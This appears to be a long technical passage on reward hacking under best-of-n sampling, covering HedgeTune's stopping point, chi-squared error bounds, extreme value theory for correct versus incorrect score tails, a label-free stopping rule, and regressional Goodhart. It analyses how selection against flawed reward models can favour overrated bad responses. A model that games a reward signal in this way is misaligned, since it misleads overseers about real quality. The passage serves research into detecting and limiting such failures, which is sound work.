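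The class also includes best-of-Poisson, a variant introduced by Khalaf and colleagues that sets the number of candidates to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. It closely approximates the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. The Poisson mean can be any positive number, so a developer can adjust the optimization pressure more finely than with a fixed whole number of candidates.

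The theorem promises less than the word "inevitable" suggests. Khalaf and colleagues state it in their conference slides as a guarantee that the expected true reward has at most one peak or trough. That allows four shapes:

- steady improvement
- a rise followed by a fall, which is reward hacking
- a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking
- steady decline

The slope of the true reward at the two ends of the reward model's ranking determines how the expected true reward changes with n. Reward hacking can occur only if the true reward rises at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top. If it rises throughout the ranking, increasing n never lowers the expected true reward.

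Even the guarantee of a single turn is too broad. Khalaf and colleagues require only that the true reward be bounded and non-negative, but V_n can turn twice under those conditions. Suppose Q is 0 below the median, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Then V_n is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.63 at n = 10,000. Their proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. Gui and colleagues' version avoids this problem by guaranteeing only that V_n has no more turns than Q, so V_n has a single peak if Q does.

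A curve averaged over prompts can have several turns even if no single prompt's curve does. Gui and colleagues point out that easy prompts might peak early in the ranking and hard prompts late, which can give the average curve two peaks. In that case, a developer would do better to examine easy and hard prompts separately.

### How HedgeTune picks a stopping point

If V_n has a single peak, a developer can look for the n at that peak and use it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding it, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both a proxy reward and a true reward. The true rewards can come from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge, even if these would take too much compute to run on every candidate. The developer does this calibration once, before deployment, and doesn't need access to the internals of the language model or the reward model.

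HedgeTune first replaces each proxy reward with its quantile in the calibration set, which gives an estimate of Q. It then treats n as a continuous number and finds where the slope of V_n is zero. The derivative of the weight n · u^(n−1) with respect to n is (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1), so the condition is

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n · ln u is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. A small increase in n therefore lowers the weight on responses below that quantile and raises it on responses above. At the solution, the effects of these two changes on true reward cancel. HedgeTune solves the equation numerically, for example by bisection, and rounds the answer to a whole number. For the second reward model in the example above, the solution is n = 21.6, which rounds to the correct answer, 22.

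HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λS). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large λ makes it ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the proxy reward equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. With the reversal in the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. At n = 50, 92% of the responses that ordinary best-of-n picks come from the top 5%, so the defect is already close to its full effect. Because they built this defect themselves, the test shows that tuning can help when a defect exists, but it doesn't measure how often defects occur. They also report that tuning reduced reward hacking on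 MMLU Pro and GPQA, two benchmarks of difficult questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The equation also holds at a trough, so a developer should check that V_n is lower on both sides of the solution. Gui and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for a graded pool, which is to compute V_n for each n and stop at the first n where one more candidate brings no gain. This finds the best n if Q has a single peak, but it could stop too early if Q has several.

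Both methods depend on the calibration set containing the defect. For the second reward model in the example, a set of 1,000 random responses has a 37% chance of including none from the top 0.1%. In that case, the estimated curve would rise all the way to the top, apart from sampling noise, and HedgeTune's equation would have no solution. A developer who concluded that n = 1,000 was safe would get a true reward of 0.294, less than half the reward from choosing a response at random.

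## How much a low average error guarantees

An auditor can sometimes bound the damage from a defect at the top of the ranking even if a sample of graded responses misses it. If a reward model's average error is small enough, a given amount of optimization can't do much harm, wherever in the ranking the errors lie. This is the best theoretical argument for average-case audits, and it gives useful guarantees for small n.

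### From the reference policy to the optimized one

Suppose S and R are on the same scale from 0 to 1, and an auditor has measured the error |S − R| on many responses from the reference policy π_ref. The optimized policy π assigns different probabilities to the same responses. Let w be the ratio π(response) / π_ref(response), so w is 3 for a response that optimization has made three times as likely. The average error under π is then the average of w · |S − R| under π_ref, a step called a change of measure.

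The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product:

average error under π ≤ √(average of w²) · √(average of (S − R)²)

Both averages on the right are over the reference policy's responses. The last factor is the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which an audit can estimate. The other factor depends on the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the ratios w are from 1:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average of (w − 1)² under π_ref

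This is the standard definition, as in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), though some authors halve it. Since w averages 1, the average of w² is 1 + χ², and the bound becomes

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · RMS error under π_ref

If the two policies are identical, χ² is zero and the multiplier is 1. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses this term in a bound for any method that reweights the reference policy's responses by score.

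### The multiplier for best-of-n

Best-of-n gives a response at quantile u a weight of n · u^(n−1), as the last section showed. Squaring this weight and integrating over u from 0 to 1 gives n²/(2n − 1), so the multiplier is n/√(2n − 1), or about √(n/2) when n is large. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the corresponding bound on χ², (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

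The table applies the bound to a reward model with an RMS error of 0.05. The fourth column assumes that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the winner's expected score is n/(n + 1). Subtracting the bound from this score gives a true reward that best-of-n is certain to reach.

| n | Multiplier | Bound on average error | Guaranteed true reward | RMS error needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
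| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0500 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.0331 |
| 16 | 2.87 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.0174 |
| 100 | 7.09 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.0071 |
| 1,000 | 22.37 | 1.12 | none | 0.0022 |

A random response has an average score of 0.5, so its average true reward is at most 0.55. The guarantee for best-of-n exceeds 0.55 from small n up to about n = 156. It peaks at n = 14, where best-of-n must beat random choice by about 0.25. An auditor can promise this without knowing where the errors are.

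At n = 1,000 the bound is 1.12, which rules out nothing because no error on this scale can exceed 1. A better proof wouldn't help much, because an RMS error of 0.05 is possible even if one response in 400 is worthless and gets the top score. Best-of-1,000 would return such a response on 92% of prompts.

Reducing the bound to 0.05 at n = 1,000 requires an RMS error of 0.0022, which allows at most one response in 200,000 to be wrong by the whole scale. To be 95% confident that such responses are rarer than that, an auditor would have to grade about 600,000 random responses and find none. The grades would also have to be finer than whole points on a scale from 0 to 100, because rounding to whole points would alone add an RMS error of about 0.0029.

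### What the audit has to measure

The bound requires errors to be measured in units of true reward. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't produce scores in those units, and knowing its preference accuracy isn't enough to convert them. Comparisons also can't determine an offset shared by all responses to a prompt. Such an offset doesn't affect which policy is best, as *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows, but it does count toward the squared error.

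An auditor could remove the offset by subtracting the average error on each prompt, but the scale would still be unknown. Sriraman and Block point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a squared error of any size. To use the bound, the auditor has to grade some responses for true reward and fit the model's scores to those grades.

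The errors must also be measured on the reference policy's own responses. If a benchmark uses other models' responses, the ratio w must compare the optimized policy with the benchmark's distribution instead. If the optimized policy writes some kind of response that the benchmark doesn't contain, w is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The same problem develops during reinforcement learning, as the policy moves away from the reward model's training responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses it by periodically retraining the reward model with each old response weighted by its ratio w, which improved results on summarization and chat. A simpler option for an auditor is to grade fresh responses from the current policy. This resets the multiplier to 1, but it grows again as soon as training continues.

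Preference accuracy also gives a guarantee if the pairs come from the reference policy. Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a random one from the reference policy. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the win rate according to the reward model differs from the true win rate by at most n times the share of pairs that the reward model gets wrong. At 80% accuracy, this limit reaches 1 at n = 5. Lowering the limit to 0.05 at n = 1,000 would require 99.995% accuracy.

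Sriraman and Block consider win rate more meaningful than expected reward for open-ended tasks, since nobody observes a numerical true reward for them. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves a close to optimal win rate, though it is still vulnerable to reward hacking when n is large. But win rate, like preference accuracy, doesn't measure how much worse a losing response is. They also prove that a small share of misranked pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected true reward.

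### Low error and high regret

Regret is the expected true reward of a comparison policy, usually the best one available, minus that of the policy in use. It depends on the reward model's errors and on how often the reference policy writes good responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the second factor by coverage, which is 1 plus the χ²-divergence of the comparison policy from the reference policy, so lower is better. If 5% of the reference policy's answers to a problem are correct and the comparison policy samples only from those, coverage is 20.

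Huang and colleagues' bound on the regret of best-of-n has two terms. One shrinks roughly as coverage divided by n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The other is √n times the RMS error, so it grows with n. They also prove a lower bound for methods that pick from the reference policy's responses using their scores. Whatever the method, some reward model with the given RMS error causes a regret of at least a quarter of √coverage times that error.

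In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) study the problem for reinforcement learning in general. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low error on its data distribution but optimizing against it produces a policy with high regret. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, but also that for any fixed expected error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

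These results are compatible because what counts as a "sufficiently low" error depends on the data distribution. If every response has probability at least p in the data and the average error is ε, then no response has an error above ε/p, and the policy that always picks the top-scoring response has regret at most ε/p. With ten equally likely responses and an average error of 0.005, the regret is at most 0.05.

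Under a different distribution, a worthless response might have a probability of 0.005 and a score of 1, while the reward model scores all the others correctly, with the best one just below 1. The average error is still 0.005, but a policy that maximizes the score returns the worthless response every time, so its regret is almost 1.

Language models are much closer to this second case. If some responses have a probability of 10^−30, the guarantee of ε/p is useless for them unless the average error ε is below 10^−30.

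Huang and colleagues built a similar example for best-of-n. An ordinary response is worth 0, an ideal response is worth 1, and a flawed response gets the top score and has a probability of 1/(2n). For n = 100 and an RMS error of 0.05, the flawed response has a probability of one in 200 and is worth 0.5. It appears among the 100 candidates 39% of the time and is always selected when it does, so the regret is at least 0.2. The change-of-measure bound for the same n and error is 0.35, which isn't far above the regret that can occur.

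### What a penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when developers regularize the policy, as RLHF does with its KL penalty. The best penalized policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(response) · e^(S/β), which helps explain why. Suppose ordinary responses are worth 0.5 and score 0.5, and one response in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1. The RMS error is about 0.03. With β at 0.04, the penalized policy multiplies the odds of the worthless response by e^12.5, or about 268,000, and returns it 99.6% of the time.

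If the worthless response had a probability of one in 10 million, the same penalized policy would return it only 2.6% of the time, whereas a policy that only maximized the score would always return it. But real reward models usually have no maximum score. If that response scored 1.5, the penalized policy would return it 99.99% of the time.

A small KL divergence also doesn't imply a small χ². For example, a policy might return one particular response 10% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference policy, which gives that response a probability of one in a billion. Its KL divergence is 1.75 nats, about the same as for best-of-15, but its multiplier is about 3,200, compared with 2.8 for best-of-15. Even if the RMS error measured in an audit were 0.00003, this policy could lose 0.1 of true reward on average.

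Huang and colleagues therefore penalize χ² directly in their method, InferenceTimePessimism. Its weights rise linearly with the score above a threshold, while the KL penalty makes them rise exponentially. In the example with one worthless response in 1,000, with β again at 0.04, the policy returns that response 1.3% of the time. Equal values of β aren't equally strict under the two penalties, because they measure distance differently, but a linear weight can't grow by a factor of 268,000 over half a point of score.

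Sriraman and Block limit the ratio more simply, by drawing many responses and returning one at random from the highest-scoring 1/M. No response becomes more than M times as likely as it was before this selection, so the multiplier is at most √M however many responses the developer draws.

### Do trained reward models resemble the worst case?

All these constructions put the errors where optimization will find them. There is no reason to expect training to do that, so a developer could reply that the worst case is irrelevant in practice. The gap between the worst case and a benign one is large. Suppose the errors and true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2 respectively. The reward model would then overestimate the true reward of the response chosen by best-of-1,000 sampling by only 0.04 on average, compared with more than 0.9 if the same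 RMS error came from one response in 400.

The experiments by Huang and colleagues partly support this reply. The experiments used best-of-n with n = 8,192, where the multiplier is 64 and a reward model needs an RMS error below 0.016 for the bound to rule out anything. None of the four reward models is likely to have come close to that. Yet with answers from Mistral-7B, a small language model, three of the four improved accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by 22%, 58% and 64% relative to the reference policy. All three also improved accuracy on the harder MATH problems.

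The fourth reward model, OASST, was the smallest. It also did harm in Yu and colleagues' experiments, lowering accuracy by 12% on GSM8K and by 20% on MATH. So training alone can put errors where they do damage, though these results suggest that better reward models have fewer such errors.

The three successes are also weaker evidence for open-ended tasks than for mathematics. When answers are either right or wrong, the theory predicts that best-of-n will be close to optimal if n is well chosen. Huang and colleagues also ran a small test on general instructions, but the results were too noisy to distinguish best-of-n from their own method.

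The reply also requires the developer to know something about how the errors are distributed, especially among high-scoring responses. A low average error can't justify expecting the benign outcome, because the bell curve and the one-in-400 defect have the same RMS error. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately for one GSM8K problem. With ARMO-RM, the largest of the four reward models, the best-scoring incorrect answer scored below the best-scoring correct one, so a large enough n would always select a correct answer from that sample. They concluded that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in some cases. A plot like this is much better evidence of safety at large n than a low average error, but they published one for only this problem.

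## Extreme value theory and the race between good and bad responses

When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n returns a correct one only if the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. The plot of ARMO-RM's scores in the last section shows this comparison for one problem, but only for the answers already sampled. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, describes how both maxima grow as n increases, and explains why two reward models with nearly the same preference accuracy can fail at very different values of n.

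### How fast a maximum grows

For a rough size of the largest of n independent draws, *Theory of Financial Risk* solves P(X > x) = 1/n, which gives the level that one draw in n exceeds on average. The answer depends heavily on the distribution:

| Distribution | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 1 − 1/n |
| Standard normal | 2.33 | 3.72 | 4.75 | roughly √(2 log n) |
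| Pareto with P(X > x) = 1/x² | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | √n |

To compare the shapes of these maxima, statisticians subtract a typical value b_n from the maximum and divide by a scale a_n. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem states that if the result settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, and doesn't just collapse to a single value, that distribution has one of three forms. *Exact extreme value statistics at mixed order transitions* (2016) sorts them by the upper tail of the original distribution:

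- Gumbel, exp(−e^(−z)), for unbounded tails that fall faster than any power of x, such as the normal distribution's
- Fréchet, exp(−z^(−α)) for positive z, for tails that fall like a power of x, such as the Pareto distribution's
- Weibull, exp(−(−z)^α) for negative z, for distributions that approach an upper limit like a power, such as the uniform distribution

The exponential distribution shows where the Gumbel form comes from. A draw exceeds log n + z with probability e^(−z)/n, so all n draws stay below that level with probability (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows.

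A single shape parameter covers all three cases. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) uses it to classify tails in tests of language models, where a positive value means Fréchet, zero means Gumbel and a negative value means Weibull. A Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a light tail. *Extreme fluctuations in noisy task-completion landscapes on scale-free networks* lists the lognormal distribution as having a Gumbel limit, although the lognormal's tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

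### Two maxima instead of one

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies this theory to tasks with checkable answers. If the reference policy answers a problem correctly with probability p, then n candidates include about np correct responses and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Each group has its own score distribution, and therefore its own maximum score.

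Yano and colleagues measure the typical lead of the highest-scoring correct response over the highest-scoring incorrect one, in units of how much these top scores vary. As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches 100% if this lead rises without limit and zero if it falls without limit. Accuracy approaches a value in between only if the lead approaches a constant, which for normal distributions requires correct and incorrect responses to have the same score distribution.

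A heavy tail in the scores therefore helps if the correct responses produce it, so it is not dangerous by itself. According to Gui and colleagues, the group with the heavier tail wins in the limit for a broad family of distributions. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the greater spread wins, and the means matter only if the spreads are also equal.

### Preference accuracy decides only the first step

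Let A be the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. Best-of-2 succeeds if both candidates are correct, with probability p², or if one is correct and scores higher, with probability 2p(1 − p)A. Subtracting the accuracy of a single draw, p, gives the value of the second candidate:

V_2 − V_1 = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

The second candidate helps if A is above 50% and hurts if A is below 50%. An audit that measures A on the reference policy's own responses thus gives the initial direction exactly. The direction at very large n depends on the upper tails, so Yano and colleagues distinguish four phases:

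| Pairwise accuracy A | Group that wins in the upper tail | Accuracy of best-of-n as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct | Rises toward 100% |
| Below 50% | Correct | Falls at first, then rises toward 100% |
| Above 50% | Incorrect | Rises at first, then falls toward zero |
| Below 50% | Incorrect | Falls toward zero |

They call the third phase reward hacking. It is the hardest to anticipate from an audit because the reward model passes a test of preference accuracy and best-of-n does improve at small n.

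The phases determine only the first step and the limit, so accuracy could in principle change direction several times in between. With normally distributed scores, it changes direction at most once, because the ratio of the two normal densities has a single turning point. The calibration curve Q(u) therefore has at most one turning point, and V_n can't have more turning points than Q.

### A small difference in accuracy, a huge difference in n

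Suppose the scores of correct responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect responses one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. To first order, the two maxima are μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) and μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n). A higher mean gives the correct responses a constant head start. A greater spread gives the incorrect ones an advantage that keeps growing, though very slowly. If μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c, the incorrect maximum catches up at

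n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

The pairwise accuracy is Φ((μ_c − μ_w)/√(σ_c² + σ_w²)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. This accuracy depends on the sum of the squared spreads, whereas n* depends on the difference between the spreads.

Suppose two reward models both give good responses a mean score of 1 and bad responses a mean score of 0, with σ_c = 1. If σ_w is 1.3, pairwise accuracy is 72.9% and n* is about 259. If σ_w is 1.1, accuracy is 74.9% and n* is about 5 × 10²¹. An audit would need a few thousand pairs to detect the two-point difference in accuracy reliably. Even then, auditors could not tell from that difference that one turnover is at a feasible n and the other is far beyond any feasible n.

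The next table gives the exact accuracy of best-of-n for both, assuming that half of the reference policy's responses are correct.

| n | σ_w = 1.3 | σ_w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 71% | 81% |
| 100 | 68% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 14% | 92% |

Preference accuracy can even rank reward models in the wrong order. A reward model with means of 1.5 and 0 and spreads of 1 and 1.6 has an accuracy of 78.7%, higher than either reward model in the table, but n* falls to about 23.

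The danger in these examples comes entirely from the unequal spreads. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) analyzes a noise model in which the scores of good and bad responses to a prompt have the same spread. Under that assumption, the incorrect maximum never catches up with the correct one, and a reward model with any accuracy above 50% is safe at every n. It therefore matters whether the spreads differ in practice, which an auditor can't determine from preference accuracy.

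### The turnover is not the best n

The formula for n* has two sources of error that work in opposite directions. First, √(2 log n) overstates the expected maximum of a normal sample. At n = 259 it gives 3.33, but the expected maximum is about 2.83. With σ_w = 1.3, the exact expected maxima are equal only at about 1,400 responses of each kind, more than five times the formula's answer.

More refined approximations also converge slowly. In *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) recount Peter Hall's 1979 result that the distribution of the maximum of n normal samples approaches the Gumbel form no faster than 1/log n, whatever constants are used to rescale it. Halving an error of that size requires squaring n. Yano and colleagues report an average error of 3–4% for their own approximation at n = 32.

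Second, accuracy starts to fall long before n*, the point where the two maxima are level. With σ_w = 1.3, the chance that a response is correct is highest at a score of 2.45 and declines at higher scores. About 5% of responses score above 2.45, so best-of-n often returns one of them even at modest n. Accuracy peaks near n = 15, and by n = 2,800, with about 1,400 responses of each kind, it has fallen back to 51%. With σ_w = 1.1, the decline begins at a score of 5.76, which only about one response in 1.9 million exceeds, and accuracy peaks near n = 1,000,000. If the two spreads are nearly equal, accuracy peaks, to first order, at the fourth root of n*.

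Yano and colleagues acknowledge that n* is a crossover scale, not the exact optimum. A developer who treated it as a safe limit would exceed the best n in both examples, though the drop at n = 259 is modest, from 71% to 64%.

### Better tails help more slowly than better sampling

Even when correct responses dominate the upper tail of reward scores, accuracy approaches 100% much more slowly than it would with a perfect selector. A perfect selector fails only if every candidate is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^n. If 5% of responses are correct, that probability is 0.6% at n = 100 and 0.004% at n = 200.

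Yano and colleagues show that when scores are normally distributed and σ_c > σ_w, the failure rate falls roughly like n to the power −((σ_c/σ_w)² − 1), apart from factors that change more slowly. With σ_c = 1.3 and σ_w = 1, the exponent is −0.69. The extreme value approximation gives −0.6, again because convergence is slow. A developer who uses the share of problems with at least one correct answer to predict the benefit of more candidates will therefore be far too optimistic.

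### Synthetic and real scores

Yano and colleagues first simulated normally distributed scores for all four combinations of higher or lower mean and greater or smaller spread, with 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of responses correct. The accuracy curves had the four predicted shapes. They also report that n* agreed well with the peak in the reward hacking phase, but the examples above show that this agreement can't hold for all parameters.

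Their tests on real scores used 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses per pair. The problems came from mathematics, formal proof and programming benchmarks. They scored the responses with six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, and ran 1,000 simulations for each n.

They report means and variances for each reward model on three sets of mathematics responses, which makes 18 combinations. Correct responses had the higher mean score in all 18, and incorrect responses had the higher variance in 16. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave correct GSM8K answers an average score of 6.4 with a variance of 2.2, and incorrect ones an average of 2.5 with a variance of 7.5. When each problem was considered separately, correct responses had the higher mean and incorrect ones the higher variance in 71% of cases. If the scores were normally distributed,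 all of the cases in that 71% would lead to reward hacking at a large enough n.

But most of them showed no sign of it in the range tested. The same Skywork model's accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192, and accuracy was also higher at the larger n for the three other reward models with detailed results. The turnover may be at an even larger n on many problems. Another likely reason is that variance is a poor guide to the upper tail. Incorrect responses' scores can vary widely because some of the responses are terrible and score very low, which doesn't harm best-of-n. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the upper tail of the incorrect responses' scores was shorter than the lower tail.

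The normal distribution also often fits badly. On MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, an older language model, the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave incorrect responses passed a test of normality on only 9% of problems, while a skewed version of the normal distribution passed on 41%. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the pass rate for the normal distribution was 5%. Yano and colleagues' general argument about two competing tails doesn't depend on normality, but the formula for n* does. The measured spreads are therefore a reason to grade some top-scoring responses, but they don't prove that accuracy will collapse.

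### A stopping rule without labels

At deployment nobody knows which candidates are correct, so a developer can't compute n* directly. Yano and colleagues estimate it from the scores alone. After each new response, their rule fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far. It treats the cluster with the higher mean as the correct responses and the other as the incorrect ones, and calculates n* from the fitted means and spreads. Sampling stops once all three of these conditions hold:

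- at least 32 responses have been scored
- the lower cluster has the greater spread
- the estimated n* is no larger than the number of responses so far

The rule then returns the highest-scoring response. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives some independent support for the shape of the fit. It also models the scores for each prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions, presents evidence that this is reasonable, and notes that the distribution with the larger variance typically determines the maximum.

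The table shows accuracy at a planned n of 8,192, first without the rule and then with it.

| Reward model | All problems | Reward hacking cases | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3%, 37.3% | 3.7%, 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.5%, 37.6% | 17.9%, 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 39.5%, 39.4% | 4.9%, 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3%, 35.0% | 5.7%, 11.6% | 32% |

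The rule's clearest benefit is that it uses a fifth to a third fewer responses with almost no loss of accuracy. It also compared well with five variants of an earlier stopping method. With an average of 1,024 responses per problem, it reached 33.9% accuracy, while the best variant with a result at that average reached 32.2%.

The rule is much weaker as protection against reward hacking. In the hacking cases, accuracy with the last reward model in the table had been 19.0% at n = 32, so the rule recovered less than half of the loss. For the three Skywork models it recovered about a third. This is probably because the rule stops too late, since it waits until the two maxima are equal and accuracy may have peaked much earlier.

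### Is the higher-scoring cluster the correct one?

As with the calibration curve, the developer can't tell from the scores alone which cluster contains the correct responses, and has to assume an answer to set the stopping rule. Suppose a fit finds a narrow upper cluster and a wide lower one. The developer should eventually stop if the correct responses are in the narrow cluster, but continue if they are in the wide one.

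Yano and colleagues tested the assumption with the true labels. Incorrect responses had the higher mean in 11.1% of cases. In most of these they also had the greater spread, so the upper cluster would be wide and the rule would never stop. It would then do no worse than ordinary best-of-n, but it would give no protection in the phase where each extra candidate lowers accuracy. The rule does harm only if the correct responses have the lower mean and the greater spread, since it may then stop before accuracy recovers. That combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point would reduce that to 0.4% and still classify 57% of all cases as potential reward hacking, down from 71%.

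These figures are encouraging for the tasks tested, but they may not carry over to others. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, Gui and colleagues found three reward models for which best-of-n lowered accuracy as soon as n exceeded 1. By n = 32, accuracy had fallen by 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points. The models' pairwise accuracy on these problems must have been below 50% on average, so a higher score was not a sign that a program was correct.

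The test also checks only half of the assumption. It compares the scores of responses known to be correct or incorrect, but the rule has to separate those two groups using unlabeled scores. A two-cluster fit always returns two clusters, even if the scores form a single skewed group. If that group has a long lower tail, as the scores in these experiments often did, the fit will tend to produce a narrow upper cluster and a wide lower one, which is the pattern that permits stopping. The clusters might then have little to do with correctness.

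*Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) guards against this problem when it separates rapid responses from considered ones by response time. It uses two clusters only if they fit the data better than one, after a penalty for the extra parameters. Yano and colleagues describe no such check. Adding one would take little effort, but it would show only that two groups exist. A developer would still have to grade some responses from each group to learn which one is correct.

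Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores, without grades for the responses, could predict where limiting n would improve accuracy. Ranking cases by this spread placed a case that benefited above one that didn't only 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from chance. Ranking them by a statistic based on graded top-scoring responses did so 98% of the time.

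## Light-tailed and heavy-tailed reward errors

A very high score can come from a very good response or from a very large error, so the spread of the top scores can't show whether best-of-n is helping. To separate the two causes, write the score as

S = R + X

where X is the reward model's error on a response. This assumes nothing yet, because X is simply S − R. The results below depend on how quickly large errors become rare, and on whether the size of the error depends on the quality of the response.

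### Three different tails

The word "tail" can mean three things here, and an auditor needs different data to measure each:

- The tail of the score S is how quickly very high scores become rare. The scores alone are enough to measure it.
- The tail of the error X is how quickly large overestimates become rare. Measuring it takes a true reward for each response, on the same scale as the score.
- The upper end of the calibration curve Q(u) is the average true reward of the top-scoring responses. Measuring it takes grades for some of those responses, but the grades don't have to be on the same scale as the scores.

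The result of best-of-n depends only on the calibration curve, and an auditor can't deduce the curve's upper end from the tail of the score distribution. Suppose every score is the sum of two independent parts. One is normally distributed, and the other follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has tails that fall only like 1/x³. The scores have the same distribution whether the Student-t part is the true reward or the error. In the first case the top-scoring responses are excellent, while in the second they are mostly ordinary responses that the reward model badly overrates.

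A light-tailed score is more reassuring because, if R and X are independent, it implies that neither has a heavy upper tail. Without independence, a heavy-tailed true reward and a heavy-tailed error could cancel out. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, acknowledge this possibility but consider it unusual, so they treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed errors.

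The tails of S and X also depend on the scale of the scores. Replacing every score S with e^S turns a normal distribution into a lognormal one, which has a heavy upper tail, but best-of-n still returns the same responses. Even on a fixed scale, the distribution of errors doesn't determine Q(u), because it doesn't show which responses have the large errors.

Strictly speaking, a language model with a limited context can write only finitely many responses, so their scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

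### Normal errors and regressional Goodhart

Suppose R and X are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. A response with score s could have any true reward r, with an error of s − r making up the rest. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density of that combination is

−r² / (2 Var(R)) − (s − r)² / (2 Var(X))

This is a quadratic in r, so the true reward of responses with score s is also normally distributed, and its mean is where the quadratic peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives r / Var(R) = (s − r) / Var(X), and therefore

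E[R | S = s] = s · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(X))

Each extra point of score is part true reward and part error, in proportion to their variances. If both variances are 1, each extra point of score adds half a point of true reward on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses then has an average score of 4.6 and an average true reward of 2.3.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, so the score overstates the winner's quality, but a higher score still means a better response on average. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In this example, the correction would halve every score, which would give the developer a realistic estimate of the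 winner's quality but wouldn't change which response best-of-n picks.

Even in this benign case, the correlation between score and true reward weakens among the top-scoring responses. With both variances at 1, it is 0.71 over all responses but only 0.25 among the top 0.1%, whose scores barely differ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation approaches zero very slowly as the cutoff rises. Expected true reward keeps rising, so *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the combination benign. An auditor who measured only the correlation among top-scoring responses could therefore wrongly flag a reward model that is safe at every n. Tail excess avoids this problem because it compares averages.

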